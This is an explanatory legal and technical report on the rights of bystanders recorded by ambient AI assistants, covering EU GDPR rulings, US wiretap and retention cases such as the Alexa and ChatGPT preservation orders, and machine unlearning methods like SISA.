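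The reply is much weaker if the company never receives readable data. Apple can't read the synced recaps, and Recall's snapshots stay on the user's PC. These designs protect Chloe from the company and from a breach of its servers, but they may also leave her with no organization she can force to act. The preamble encourages manufacturers to build products with data protection in mind, but it doesn't oblige a manufacturer that isn't a controller or processor to do so.

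### Notice to the people recorded

Stockholm's public transport company equipped its ticket inspectors with body cameras from December 2018. The cameras recorded pictures and sound throughout each shift, in a memory that continually overwrote itself (Pingen, *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport*, 2026). Each recording lasted one minute by default (A&O Shearman, *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information*, 2026). An ambient assistant's buffer works in much the same way.

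The Swedish regulator fined the company 16 million kronor in June 2021 for several breaches of the GDPR, including giving passengers too little information, PPC Land reports. The company replied that it had collected the data indirectly, and the GDPR's notice rules depend on how data is collected. Under Article 13, a controller that collects data from the person concerned must inform that person at the time. Under Article 14, a controller that gets the data from another source usually has up to a month, and may not have to give notice at all if that would take disproportionate effort.

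In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that Article 13 applied. According to its press release on the case, *GDPR* (2025), data obtained by observing someone count as collected directly, even if the person does nothing and doesn't know about it. The notice can have two layers, with the most important information on a sign and the rest somewhere easy to reach. Together, the layers must include who the controller is, its purposes and legal basis, who will receive the data, how long the data will be kept, and the person's rights to access and erasure.

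No signal on current devices comes close to this. The white light on the Limitless pendant shows only that it is recording. Siri Recap doesn't show people nearby even that. A label on Dana's device with the company's name, the storage period and a code to scan would be a cheap first layer, although Chloe would have to see it before she starts talking.

Article 13 applies less clearly to the company behind Dana's device, and the ruling doesn't settle the question. In Stockholm, the people wearing the cameras worked for the controller, whereas Dana is the company's customer. The company could argue that it got the recording from her, since the Court says that collection is indirect if the controller has no direct contact with the person and uses another source. Chloe could reply that the company's own product observed her. Her reply seems stronger if the device streams sound straight to the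 company, and weaker if Dana chooses to upload a file.

The Board's voice-assistant guidelines require companies to inform registered users, other users, and people whom the assistant records by accident. If a company discovers that it has collected data by accident, it must check whether it has a legal basis for keeping the data and delete them if it doesn't. The guidelines also advise filtering out background voices. But the Board wrote the guidelines for assistants that wait for a wake word and overhear guests only by mistake. An ambient assistant records guests in normal use, so the company would need a legal basis from the start.

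### Finding a legal basis

Article 6 lists six legal bases, and three of them might fit an overheard conversation. The first is consent, which Chloe never gave. The second is a contract, but it has to be with Chloe, and she hasn't signed one.

The remaining legal basis is legitimate interests. The controller must have a lawful interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must show that Chloe's interests and rights don't outweigh it. Her reasonable expectations count in this balance. Helping Ben remember when to drive her to an appointment might pass this test. Training a speech model on her remark is harder to justify, because she gains little from it and would hardly expect it when visiting a friend.

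The news about Chloe's treatment is health data, which Article 9 prohibits using unless one of its own exceptions applies, such as explicit consent. Legitimate interests is not one of those exceptions, so the company might be allowed to keep the news about Chloe's job but not the news about her health.

The Court made this stricter in 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority. If a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when collecting them, the ban covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. A recording of an evening in Dana's kitchen fits this description fairly well. FENCE comes fairly close to what the ruling requires by excluding whole conversations, though it misses some health topics.

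A literal reading of the ruling would forbid almost any recording of home life, because people often mention their health. Regulators have been less strict about cameras. Under the Board's video guidelines, footage of someone in a wheelchair isn't automatically health data, but it becomes health data when the controller uses it to draw conclusions about that person's health. This argument is harder to make for an ambient assistant, because when it writes "Chloe starts treatment in March", it has already turned the sound into a statement about her health.

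### Chloe asks for her data

If the company is a controller and Chloe asks what it holds about her, Article 15 entitles her to a copy of that data. She is also entitled to know why the company processes it, who receives it, how long it will be stored and where it came from. The company normally has a month to answer.

To act on a request from a guest, Chloe, the controller first has to find her in its recordings. If the system doesn't label speakers, it may have no record that any of the voices is hers. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller doesn't have to collect extra information just to identify people. If it can show that it can't identify Chloe, her rights to access, correction and erasure don't apply unless she supplies information that makes it possible. This rule is sensible because the law would otherwise push companies to take a voiceprint of every guest.

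Chloe can supply details such as Dana's address, the date, the approximate time and what Chloe talked about. In its video guidelines, the Board expects people to say when they were in view of a camera, and accepts that a controller may be unable to find someone if it would have to go through a large amount of footage. That excuse is much weaker for an assistant that can search by meaning. If Dana can ask "Which of our friends is changing jobs?" and get an answer, the company can't easily claim that Chloe's remark is impossible to find. The company would have a better excuse if it held only encrypted files that it couldn't read.

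A voice sample from Chloe would make the search more reliable, but the company would have to compare it with every voice in the recordings, including Ben's. Using a voice to identify someone is biometric processing, which Article 9 also restricts. The voice-assistant guidelines say that voice recognition should run only when a user starts it, not permanently on every voice the assistant hears.

The company also has to check that the request comes from Chloe. Her employer could probably supply her name, and might guess the other details needed to pass as her. If the company's checks are poor, an outsider could use the right of access to get the conversation.

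A copy of the conversation would also contain Ben's half, and under Article 15, giving a copy must not harm other people's rights. According to the preamble, the company can't use this as a reason to refuse to give Chloe any information. It could remove Ben's words, or send Chloe only the notes about her. This would work well for the note "Chloe plans to resign" but badly for a joke that makes no sense without his reply. Dana also has an interest, because the answer shows a guest what the household's device records.

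### Chloe asks for deletion

Article 17 lets Chloe demand erasure on several grounds, including that the company no longer needs the data or never had a legal basis for processing it. If the company relies on legitimate interests, she can also object, and it must then stop processing her data unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh hers. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for legal claims and freedom of expression.

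Chloe's claim over the treatment details should succeed fairly easily if no Article 9 exception applies. The appointment is harder because Ben promised to drive her and wants to keep the date, but a date with "clinic" next to it is still health data. The best solution is probably for the company to delete the conversation and leave Ben only the reminder "drive Chloe, 9 a.m.", which satisfies data minimization and gives him what he needs.

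The company also has to erase the summary and profile derived from the audio, since they too are personal data about Chloe. If it has passed the data on, Article 19 requires it to tell the recipients about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

If the summary wrongly says that Chloe plans to take clients with her, she may want it corrected or kept as evidence rather than deleted. Article 18 lets her demand restriction in some of these cases, for example while the company checks a disputed fact. The company then stores the data but may use them only for a few purposes, such as legal claims or protecting another person's rights. Restriction is in effect a legal recall rule. An assistant that follows it stops mentioning Chloe's resignation to anyone, though the file still exists.

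All of these requests go to the company. If the only copy is on Dana's own device and Dana is exempt, Chloe can ask Dana, but the GDPR doesn't require Dana to comply.

### When a remark reaches the model's weights

If the company trained a model on conversations from Dana's kitchen, Chloe's rights may extend to the model itself, depending on whether its weights contain personal data.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a large language model doesn't store personal data, because its weights hold fragments and statistical relationships rather than texts about people. On this view, Chloe could still make requests about the training data and the model's answers, but not about the weights.

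The European Data Protection Board disagreed in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted that December at the request of the Irish regulator. The Board says that regulators have to judge each model separately, and that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely, considering all the means that someone could reasonably use:

- that somebody extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model;
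- that somebody obtains such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident.

A model built to provide information about people in its training data can't be anonymous. A model that a company had fine-tuned on one household's conversations to answer questions about them would therefore probably not count as anonymous. A general speech model whose training data included Chloe's remark once among millions of others is much more likely to count, but the company would have to document its tests.

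The Board's approach is the more convincing of the two, since weights don't have to look like text for someone to get the text back out. But it is harder to apply, because the answer can change when somebody invents a better attack.

If a company trained the model unlawfully, regulators can order it to delete some or all of the training data, or even the model. But if the company has made the model truly anonymous, the Board says that the GDPR doesn't apply to its later use and that the unlawful training doesn't affect that use. The opinion doesn't solve the technical problem of erasing one person's data from a model without deleting the whole model.

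### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. None of the GDPR changes had become law by early December 2026.

The Council, which represents the EU's governments, was due to agree its position in June. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports that Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. The Council reached agreement on October 21, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, and that the European Parliament should have its own position in February. That date looks optimistic, because the campaign group noyb counted more than 1,000 privacy amendments in Parliament for its *Ranking*, and on December 7 Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported that talks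 there had paused because of a split in the largest party group. Once Parliament has a position, it still has to negotiate a final text with the Council.

The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), contains the wording of several proposals. The October text has replaced it, so details may have changed.

| Point | GDPR now | Proposed change |
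|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Any information about an identifiable person | The Commission would narrow the definition; the Council would keep it |
| AI and legitimate interests | Possible, depending on the case | A separate article would confirm it |
| Health data left over in training sets or models | Prohibited without an Article 9 exception | Allowed if incidental, with safeguards |
| Access requests | The controller may refuse unfounded or excessive ones | More requests would count as abusive |
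| Notice at collection | Required unless the person already has the information | An exemption for simple dealings, such as a craftsman's with a client |
| Biometric data | Prohibited without an Article 9 exception | An exception for confirming a claimed identity |

The Commission's definition of personal data could have hurt Chloe most. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that data would not necessarily have counted as personal just because they could be used to identify someone. A company with unlabeled summaries might then have said that they weren't personal data in its hands, since it couldn't tell who Chloe was. Article 11 at least lets her supply the details needed to identify her. IAPP reports that the Board and the EU's data protection supervisor objected that a definition should set out "what personal data is, instead of what it is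 not". The Council has sided with them.

The fiercest dispute is about AI. noyb's *AI* says the Council's text would automatically make it lawful to use personal data "in the context of AI", even data about people who have never been the company's customers. Chloe is such a person, and nearly everything an ambient assistant does, including listening, happens in that context. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* describes the change more mildly, saying that Article 6 remains the legal basis, with a right to object. The June draft also kept the balancing test, under which a company can't rely on its interest if the person's rights outweigh it. noyb may therefore be overstating how automatic the permission is. But it is right that adding a reference to the right to object changes little, because that right already exists. The right is also nearly useless to someone who doesn't know that a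 device recorded her.

The exception for leftover health data would probably not cover the conversation in the kitchen. The June draft limits it to data that a company didn't mean to collect and tried to avoid, and excludes data that an AI system acquires directly while people are using it. It is less clear what happens if the company later trains a model on the transcripts. A company that finds such data in a model would have to erase them. If erasing them proved impossible or took a manifestly disproportionate effort, the company would have to keep them out of the model's answers instead, which would replace a retention rule with a recall rule.

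Chloe's right of access could become weaker. In 2023 the Court held that a patient could demand a free copy of medical records even to prepare a claim against a dentist. EDRi (2026), an association of digital rights groups, warns that the Commission's proposal would let companies refuse or charge for requests that aren't exclusively about data protection. If Chloe wanted the recording for a dispute with her employer, the company could then refuse. The June draft is better for her because the company would have to show an abusive intention, for example that she offered to withdraw the request in return for a benefit.

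The notice exemption is unlikely to weaken the body-camera ruling for these devices, because the exemption excludes anyone who handles large amounts of personal data. The biometric exception is also narrow. It covers a one-to-one check, such as confirming that a speaker claiming to be Ben is Ben, if he controls the voiceprint. This would help an assistant verify who is asking a question, but it would not allow the device to search the voices in the kitchen for Chloe's, which it would need to do to find her data.

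## United States law on recording, keeping and preserving

If Dana's kitchen is in the United States, Chloe has far fewer rights against the company behind the device. No general federal law limits how long a company may keep a recording of an adult. Some states have their own limits, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. It used that power, along with a children's privacy law, against Amazon over Alexa.

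### What Amazon kept after users pressed delete

The Department of Justice sued Amazon on the FTC's behalf in May 2023. When someone spoke to Alexa, Amazon saved an audio file and a transcript, and it told users they could delete their voice recordings at any time. According to the Department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), until mid-2019 Amazon deleted only the audio. It kept the transcripts in "residual data stores", where it could still use them to improve its products. The play button and the text both disappeared from the user's screen, so users had no reason to suspect that Amazon still had the transcript.

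Amazon took even longer to fix how it deleted location data from the Alexa app. It discovered in February 2018 that deletion requests weren't reaching some secondary copies. It marked the problem as corrected in October 2018, found in April 2019 that it wasn't, and kept finding new errors until early 2022. The complaint also alleges that 30,000 employees had access to voice recordings for about a year, and that roughly half had no business need for it.

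The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers children under 13, and the FTC's rule under it lets parents have their child's data deleted. The rule already barred companies from keeping the data longer than reasonably necessary. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, and by default Amazon kept their recordings forever, even if a child had stopped using Alexa years earlier. Children speak differently from adults, so their recordings were valuable to Amazon for training Alexa to understand them.

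Amazon said it kept children's voice recordings to respond to commands, let parents review them, and improve speech recognition. The government replied that Amazon needs a recording for only a few seconds to answer a command, and that neither of the other purposes requires keeping recordings forever. Samuel Levine, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in a statement published by the FTC that companies can't keep children's data "forever for any reason, and certainly not to train their algorithms".

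Testing each purpose separately works well for a smart speaker that responds to commands, but it is harder to do with an ambient assistant, whose purpose is to answer questions that somebody may ask next year.

### What the Alexa order left in place

Amazon settled for $25 million without admitting or denying the allegations. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) requires Amazon to:

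- delete a child's personal information once the child's profile has been inactive for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep it;
- delete voice and location data when a user asks, and children's data when a parent asks;
- stop misrepresenting what it keeps, who has access to it and how users can delete it;
- not use deleted information to create or improve any "data product", which includes models, inferences and other derived data.

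The last duty applies only to the future, because the order expressly lets Amazon keep using any data product it created before it processed the deletion. If Amazon had already trained a speech model on a child's voice, the parent could get the recording deleted, but Amazon could keep the model. On the day it announced the Alexa settlement, the FTC also announced one requiring Ring, Amazon's camera company, to delete models derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. The Alexa order is therefore weaker than it had to be, at least if Amazon could have identified the affected models.

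A second gap would matter more to Chloe. The order defines voice information as audio files and "full-text transcripts". A summary is neither, and seems to fit the definition of a data product instead. Read literally, the order would make Amazon delete the transcript in which Chloe says she plans to resign but let it keep using an existing note that reads "Chloe plans to resign". This probably mattered little for a speaker that mostly set timers and played songs, but summaries are the main thing to delete from a device that writes notes all day.

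The deletion duty also applies only to requests made through a mechanism that Amazon provides. A guest without an account may not have one.

After the case, the FTC advised other businesses to delete relevant files from backups and separate databases too. But that advice concerns a children's privacy law, and most people who visit Dana's kitchen are adults.

### Limits on keeping data

The FTC has since tightened the children's rule. Under eCFR's *Data retention and deletion requirements*, companies may not keep children's personal information indefinitely, and they must publish a written policy stating their purposes, their business need for keeping the information and a timeframe for deleting it. Companies had until April 22, 2026, to comply, according to Fenwick's *What the Amended COPPA Rule Means for Data Retention Practices*. Bedoya (2025), then an FTC commissioner, singled out the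 express ban on indefinite retention as important and pointed to the FTC's repeated lawsuits over old data.

The rule doesn't set a maximum number of days for keeping data. A company may count the retention period from the child's last use of the service if it has a business reason, so a family that uses a device daily could wait a long time for deletion. The FTC's commentary also calls for separate parental consent before a company gives children's data to others to train AI (Data Protection Report, 2025).

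An exception for voice lets a company collect audio of a child speaking without a parent's consent if it uses the audio only to respond to the child's specific request and deletes it immediately afterwards. This fits a child asking a speaker for a song, but not a child whom the device overhears talking to a parent, because that child hasn't requested anything.

Suppose Chloe had brought her nine-year-old daughter. If the rule applied to Dana's device, Chloe could have her daughter's remarks deleted but not her own. But the rule covers only services directed at children and companies that actually know they are collecting a child's data. The maker of a general household device could say it did not know a child was in the room, though that would be harder to argue if its own model had written "Chloe's daughter, 9" in the notes.

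For adults, the limits come from state law. Virginia's privacy law, which is typical, restricts a company to data that is reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed to the consumer. A company that discloses a broad purpose, such as helping users remember anything they may want later, therefore gets broad permission. European law, by contrast, requires the purpose to be specific.

Under Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which has applied to data processing since April 2026, a company may collect only the data reasonably necessary to provide a product or service requested by the person the data is about, not data for a purpose the company chooses. Collecting, storing or using sensitive data, including health data, must be strictly necessary to provide that product or service.

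Chloe hasn't requested any product, so under a literal reading of Maryland's law the company couldn't collect her remark. That reading would give bystanders the strongest protection in the country. It would also stop an assistant from noting a friend's birthday, so the state may well adopt a narrower one. Only the state can enforce the law, so Chloe can't sue under it.

Illinois has a narrower law that she could enforce herself. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get written consent before it collects a voiceprint. The company must destroy the voiceprint once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.

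| Law | Limit on keeping data | Who defines the purpose | What it offers Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal children's rule | As long as reasonably necessary, never indefinitely | The company, in a written policy | Deletion of her daughter's data, if the device is covered |
| Virginia | What the disclosed purposes require | The company, in its disclosures | Little |
| Maryland | For health data, what is strictly necessary for a requested product | The person the data is about, by requesting a product | Possibly a lot, but only the state can enforce it |
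| Illinois | Voiceprints, for three years at most after the last interaction | The company, in a written policy | A right to sue over a voiceprint she didn't agree to |

The Illinois law therefore makes it risky for a company to find and delete Chloe's remarks by her voice.

### Who has to agree to a recording

Bystanders can also turn to wiretapping and eavesdropping laws. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows a recording if one party to the conversation consents. About a dozen states require everyone's consent, at least for private conversations, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and New Hampshire. New Hampshire's Department of Justice is reviewing Apple's watch.

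If Ben wears a watch that summarizes his conversation with Chloe, his own consent is enough under federal law because he is a party to the conversation. The exception is if he recorded her to commit a separate crime or tort, such as blackmail. In a state that requires every party's consent, he would also need Chloe's.

Dana is in a weaker legal position, even though the device is in Dana's own kitchen. Dana is upstairs and isn't a party to the conversation, so even the one-party rule requires consent from Ben or Chloe. A court might infer Ben's consent if he keeps talking near the device when he knows that it listens. If he has forgotten about it, or Dana never told him, there may be no consent. One-party consent, often described as the permissive rule, is less permissive for ambient assistants because they keep listening when their owners leave the room and are no longer part of the conversation.

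The same problem arises when a watch summarizes strangers' conversation in a café, but there the wearer has a better defense. The federal law protects spoken conversation only if the speakers can reasonably expect that nobody is intercepting it. People talking loudly at the next table have a weak claim to that expectation, while the partner whose therapy session Cox's watch summarized had a much stronger one.

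### Transcribing without saving the audio

Apple's best-known promise is that its watch doesn't keep sound. A lawsuit against Granola, a note-taking program for meetings, may show how much such a promise protects a company under these laws. Granola captures sound from the user's microphone and computer and transcribes it live. The company says it doesn't record or save audio. Unlike its competitors, Granola doesn't send a visible bot into the meeting, and its website advertised that "Other people in the room won't know it's there."

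According to Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), Granola can warn other participants with a chat message and a video watermark, but both are off by default. Granola also uses anonymized meeting data to improve its models on some plans unless the user opts out. Participants without Granola accounts can't opt out themselves, as Bleicher and Landis note in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (2026).

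The wording of the laws favors the plaintiffs on the issue of missing audio. Federal law defines interception as using a device to acquire the contents of a communication, whether or not anyone saves them. California's section 632 prohibits using a device to "eavesdrop upon or record" a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, so a company could violate it without making a recording. Section 631 covers intercepting communications in transit over a wire, which could include an online meeting but not a conversation in a kitchen.

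The federal claim has a different weakness, because federal law requires only one party's consent and the Granola user consented. The plaintiffs argue that this consent doesn't protect Granola because it acted for a criminal or tortious purpose by violating California law. Barnes & Thornburg doubts this argument will succeed, since the federal appeals court for the region requires a purpose separate from the interception itself.

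No court has decided the Granola case, but an August 2026 ruling on its competitor Otter.ai gives some indication of how one might. Otter argued that it was merely a tool of the person who had switched it on, but Judge Eumi Lee let the main federal and California wiretapping claims proceed. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept the conversations and used them for its own purposes, including developing AI models. That supported treating Otter as a third party listening in.

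The ruling only decided whether the case could continue, so Otter may still win. Otter also saves recordings, so the case is an imperfect test of live transcription that keeps no audio. But *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the surviving claims include real-time interception. Interception doesn't depend on what the company saves afterwards. On present evidence, transcribing speech without keeping the audio probably can violate these laws, and discarding the audio is a poor defense.

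The company's use of the text may matter more. Some California judges go further than the Otter ruling and ask only whether a vendor is capable of using the conversations for its own purposes. Wilson Sonsini (2025) describe a case that went forward against ConverseNow, whose AI takes phone orders for restaurants. Under this test, a company strengthens its defense by making the text unreadable to its own staff. Apple has largely done this, so it would be hard to portray as an eavesdropper. Apple's design does much less to protect Ben if Chloe sues him, because the wearer can still read the recap.

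Other courts have been more skeptical. In January 2026, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a claim over AI transcription of calls to dental clinics (Holland & Knight, 2026). The plaintiff had sued only under federal law, which exempts equipment that a communications provider uses in the ordinary course of its business. The defendants included RingCentral, which ran the phone service. The maker of a pendant would find this exemption harder to invoke.

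A bystander also has to show harm. In July 2026 a court dismissed a case over Google's Gemini reading private messages, because the plaintiffs couldn't identify any personal information it had accessed. They have since amended their complaint. In the Otter case, however, Judge Lee accepted the recording, transcription and retention of the plaintiffs' private conversations as a plausible injury. Chloe might struggle to prove that the device recorded, transcribed or kept her conversations, because she has no account in which to look up what it heard.

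People are still bringing such cases. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* reports a wearer's allegation that Meta's glasses recorded several conversations without the trigger words. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a similar claim in Pennsylvania over software that takes notes during medical visits.

State legislators have mostly concentrated on notice. California's SB 1130 would have required a prominent light, sound or other signal on recording wearables sold from 2028. It would also have made it a crime to record people without explicit consent in parts of businesses where they reasonably expect privacy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2026. *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for legislation but thought the bill too broad,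 partly because it could cover smartwatches. The required signal would have let Chloe know that a device was recording, but the bill wouldn't have limited how long anyone kept the recording.

A Louisiana law enacted in 2026 requires people wearing smart glasses to tell those they are talking to when they are recording or transcribing, with some exceptions. Because the law mentions transcribing, it avoids a dispute over whether it applies when no audio is saved. It doesn't require wearers to tell other people nearby, such as those at the next table.

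### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

All these laws restrict recording or keeping data, but a court can also order a company to keep data it would otherwise delete. This is called a preservation order, and the largest one so far for an AI assistant came out of a copyright dispute.

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for using their articles to train its models. They wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their work, and worried that people who used it to get around paywalls would delete those chats. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had deleted and data that privacy laws might require OpenAI to erase.

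OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The order required it to keep them indefinitely for users of the free service and most paid plans, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the dispute. The order didn't affect business customers whose contracts provided for zero data retention, because OpenAI never stored their conversations.

One user tried to join the case to object, and called the order a nationwide surveillance program. Wang rejected the comparison because a private company was holding the data for the limited purpose of a lawsuit. She was right that preserving chats is different from disclosing them. OpenAI applied a strict recall rule by keeping the chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. But a stored chat can leak, and another court or the police can ask for it. Users also couldn't opt out, even if they had deleted something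 for good reason.

OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI went back to its usual 30-day retention period for them. It still had to keep the chats it had already saved and continue preserving data from accounts the publishers had identified.

The publishers then sought some of the conversations themselves. OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million chats but later proposed to search it and hand over only the relevant ones, arguing that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The judges reasoned that even chats without any newspaper text were relevant, because they could help show whether OpenAI's use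 of the articles was fair.

The sample came from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, before the preservation order. A user who deleted a chat in 2023 therefore probably kept it out of the publishers' hands, but deleting it while the order was in force was too late.

Removing identifying details protects the account holder better than it protects the people discussed in the chat. If Ben had asked ChatGPT how to support his friend Chloe, who was starting treatment and leaving her job at a particular clinic, a colleague might still recognize her after both names were deleted.

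Stein also distinguished the chats from secretly wiretapped phone calls because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily sent their messages to OpenAI. That reasoning fits Ben, but Chloe never sent anything to an assistant, so her overheard remark is closer to a wiretapped call. A judge who followed Stein's reasoning would have good reason to protect an ambient assistant's recordings more strictly than the chats, at least where bystanders speak.

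### The doorbell video that wasn't supposed to exist

Police usually want data from a single household. After a man died at a house in Bentonville, Arkansas, in 2015, investigators served Amazon with a warrant for recordings from the homeowner's Echo speaker. Amazon resisted until the homeowner, who was the suspect, agreed to release them. Prosecutors later dropped the murder charge, though it isn't clear that the recordings influenced that decision much.

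In February 2026, police were investigating the disappearance of 84-year-old Nancy Guthrie in Arizona. Somebody had removed the Nest camera from her front door. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the local sheriff, the camera's software had detected movement the night she disappeared, but no video was available, partly because Guthrie didn't have a subscription. Days later, the FBI released footage of a masked, armed person at her door. Its director, Kash Patel, said investigators had recovered the footage from "residual data located in backend systems".

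Google, which owns Nest, helped recover the footage. According to Android Authority, the footage "shouldn't have technically existed", because Google requires a subscription for video recording. Some Nest models save short clips for a few hours without a subscription, so the camera may have uploaded a clip that Guthrie could no longer view but that stayed on Google's servers. This is a guess, but it would fit Google's general policy, which allows about two months to remove deleted data from its active systems and up to six months to remove it from backups.

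The recovery helped the investigation, but it also means that an owner who can't see any footage shouldn't conclude that the company has none. Alexa users made the same mistake when Amazon kept transcripts that they could no longer see. Chloe would likewise be unwise to rely on Dana's assurance that the kitchen device has deleted a conversation, even if Dana has checked.

Police generally need a warrant to make a company hand over the contents of stored messages or recordings. A company may also volunteer them in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, such as a suspected kidnapping. Bystanders who were recorded have no part in the decision under either rule.

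### What a promise to forget is worth

A court can order a company to keep data it has promised to delete, and most privacy policies allow for this in a line about legal obligations. The owner may also have to keep data, since anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit has a duty to preserve relevant evidence. If Chloe's employer threatened to sue Ben for helping her take clients, Ben would have to save the relevant summary instead of letting Siri Recap delete it after seven days.

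A promise to delete recordings is more reliable when a company keeps little from the start. A court can't order anyone to produce a recording that was deleted in the ordinary course of business before anyone expected a dispute. The exemption for zero-retention customers in the ChatGPT case supports this.

A company that doesn't save audio can't promise that a court will never order it to start. In 2007 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site, to start saving visitor data that it had deliberately not logged. The data stayed in its servers' memory for a few hours at most, but the judge decided that this was enough to count as stored information. A court could in principle treat the audio buffer in Apple's watch the same way. But rebuilding the watch to save private conversations would be a far greater burden than switching on a server log, and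 it might violate wiretapping laws, so such an order seems unlikely.

Encryption that leaves only Ben with the key helps less, though he could then contest a demand. Chloe can't contest an order sent to a company she has never dealt with.

Still, the case for preserving evidence is strong. If courts couldn't order it, a company being sued could delete the proof and claim it was protecting privacy. The publishers couldn't test what ChatGPT had reproduced if OpenAI deleted the logs each month, and the FTC couldn't have shown what Amazon kept if Amazon could have erased its records once the investigation began. Bystanders can need evidence too, as Chloe would if a summary wrongly said she planned to take clients with her.

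This is a good argument for preserving particular records once someone has a reason to want them, but a weak one for recording everyone in case the records are needed later. The ChatGPT order was too broad. The parties eventually managed with a sample and a list of accounts, and they could probably have started with those, before OpenAI had saved several months of chats that its users thought they had deleted.

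Federal law already has a narrower tool for criminal cases. Police can require a provider to preserve a particular account's existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while they apply for a warrant. A short default retention period combined with quick preservation requests would suit ambient assistants well, but investigators who arrive after the data has expired would get nothing. With a seven-day limit, the FBI might have missed the video from Guthrie's door if the search had started a week later.

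## What machine unlearning can and cannot delete

A seven-day limit can remove a recording and its transcript, but if the company trained a model on them during that week, the model keeps what it learned. Training on Chloe's remark slightly changes many of the model's weights, and other examples change the same weights, so the company can't find a "Chloe" entry and delete it. Machine unlearning tries to undo the effect of chosen training data without discarding the whole model.

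### Which products train on what they pick up

Meta trains its speech technology on the voice recordings it stores from its glasses. If Ben deletes a recording, Meta doesn't promise to change any model already trained on it. Meta says it doesn't train AI on photos and videos that stay in the phone's gallery, but pictures the wearer shares with Meta AI fall under that service's policy.

Amazon trains models on requests to Alexa, and says that after deleting a user's data it "may continue to retain and use the systems trained on your data". Google (2026) uses data from its Gemini apps to improve its generative models. Tom's Guide's *Google is using AI to make its Nest security cameras a lot smarter* reports an earlier statement about home cameras, in which a spokesperson said Google wouldn't train Gemini on customers' videos without their explicit consent.

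Other products only retrieve what they store. Microsoft doesn't train models on Recall's snapshots, according to Windows Central's *How Microsoft promises to keep Windows Recall data safe on Copilot+ PCs*. Apple says its servers use the text behind a Siri Recap only to fulfill the request. But Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* describes a voluntary program under which the company may fine-tune models on transcripts of what people say to Siri. Read literally, that description would include a question Ben asks Siri about a Live Rewind snippet.

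When Amazon bought Bee, The Independent reported that Bee's website ruled out using data for AI training, but that it wasn't clear whether Amazon would keep the policy.

Deleting Chloe's remark from a product that only retrieves stored data means finding every copy and every record derived from it. If the company has trained a model on the remark, it also has to address the remark's effect on that model.

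### Retraining without the data

The strictest standard is exact unlearning, as defined in *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019). A company could train a model on data that includes Chloe's remark and then unlearn the remark, or it could train on the same data without the remark from the start. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so each method can produce many different models. Unlearning is exact if both methods produce the same distribution of models.

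Approximate unlearning requires only that the result be similar to a model retrained without the deleted data. Some methods come with a mathematical bound on the difference, but most methods used on language models rely on test scores.

Retraining from scratch on *D* is exact by definition, but it costs as much as training the original model. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper exact method called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

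1. The company divides its training data into shards, say 20 of equal size, and puts each example in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, so that an example affects only one model.
3. It divides each shard into slices, say 50. It trains the model on the first slice, then adds the second, and so on, saving the weights before each addition.
4. To answer a question, it runs all 20 models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote.

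To delete Chloe's remark, the company finds the shard that contains it and restores that shard's model to the weights saved before the remark's slice was added. It then retrains the model from there without the remark. The other 19 models weren't trained on the remark, so they don't change.

One deletion therefore affects 5% of the training data. Even with slicing, a randomly placed deletion requires repeating about two-thirds of the shard's training on average, if the model makes the same number of passes at every stage. This is because the later stages include all the earlier slices and take the longest. The company also has to store up to 1,000 sets of weights.

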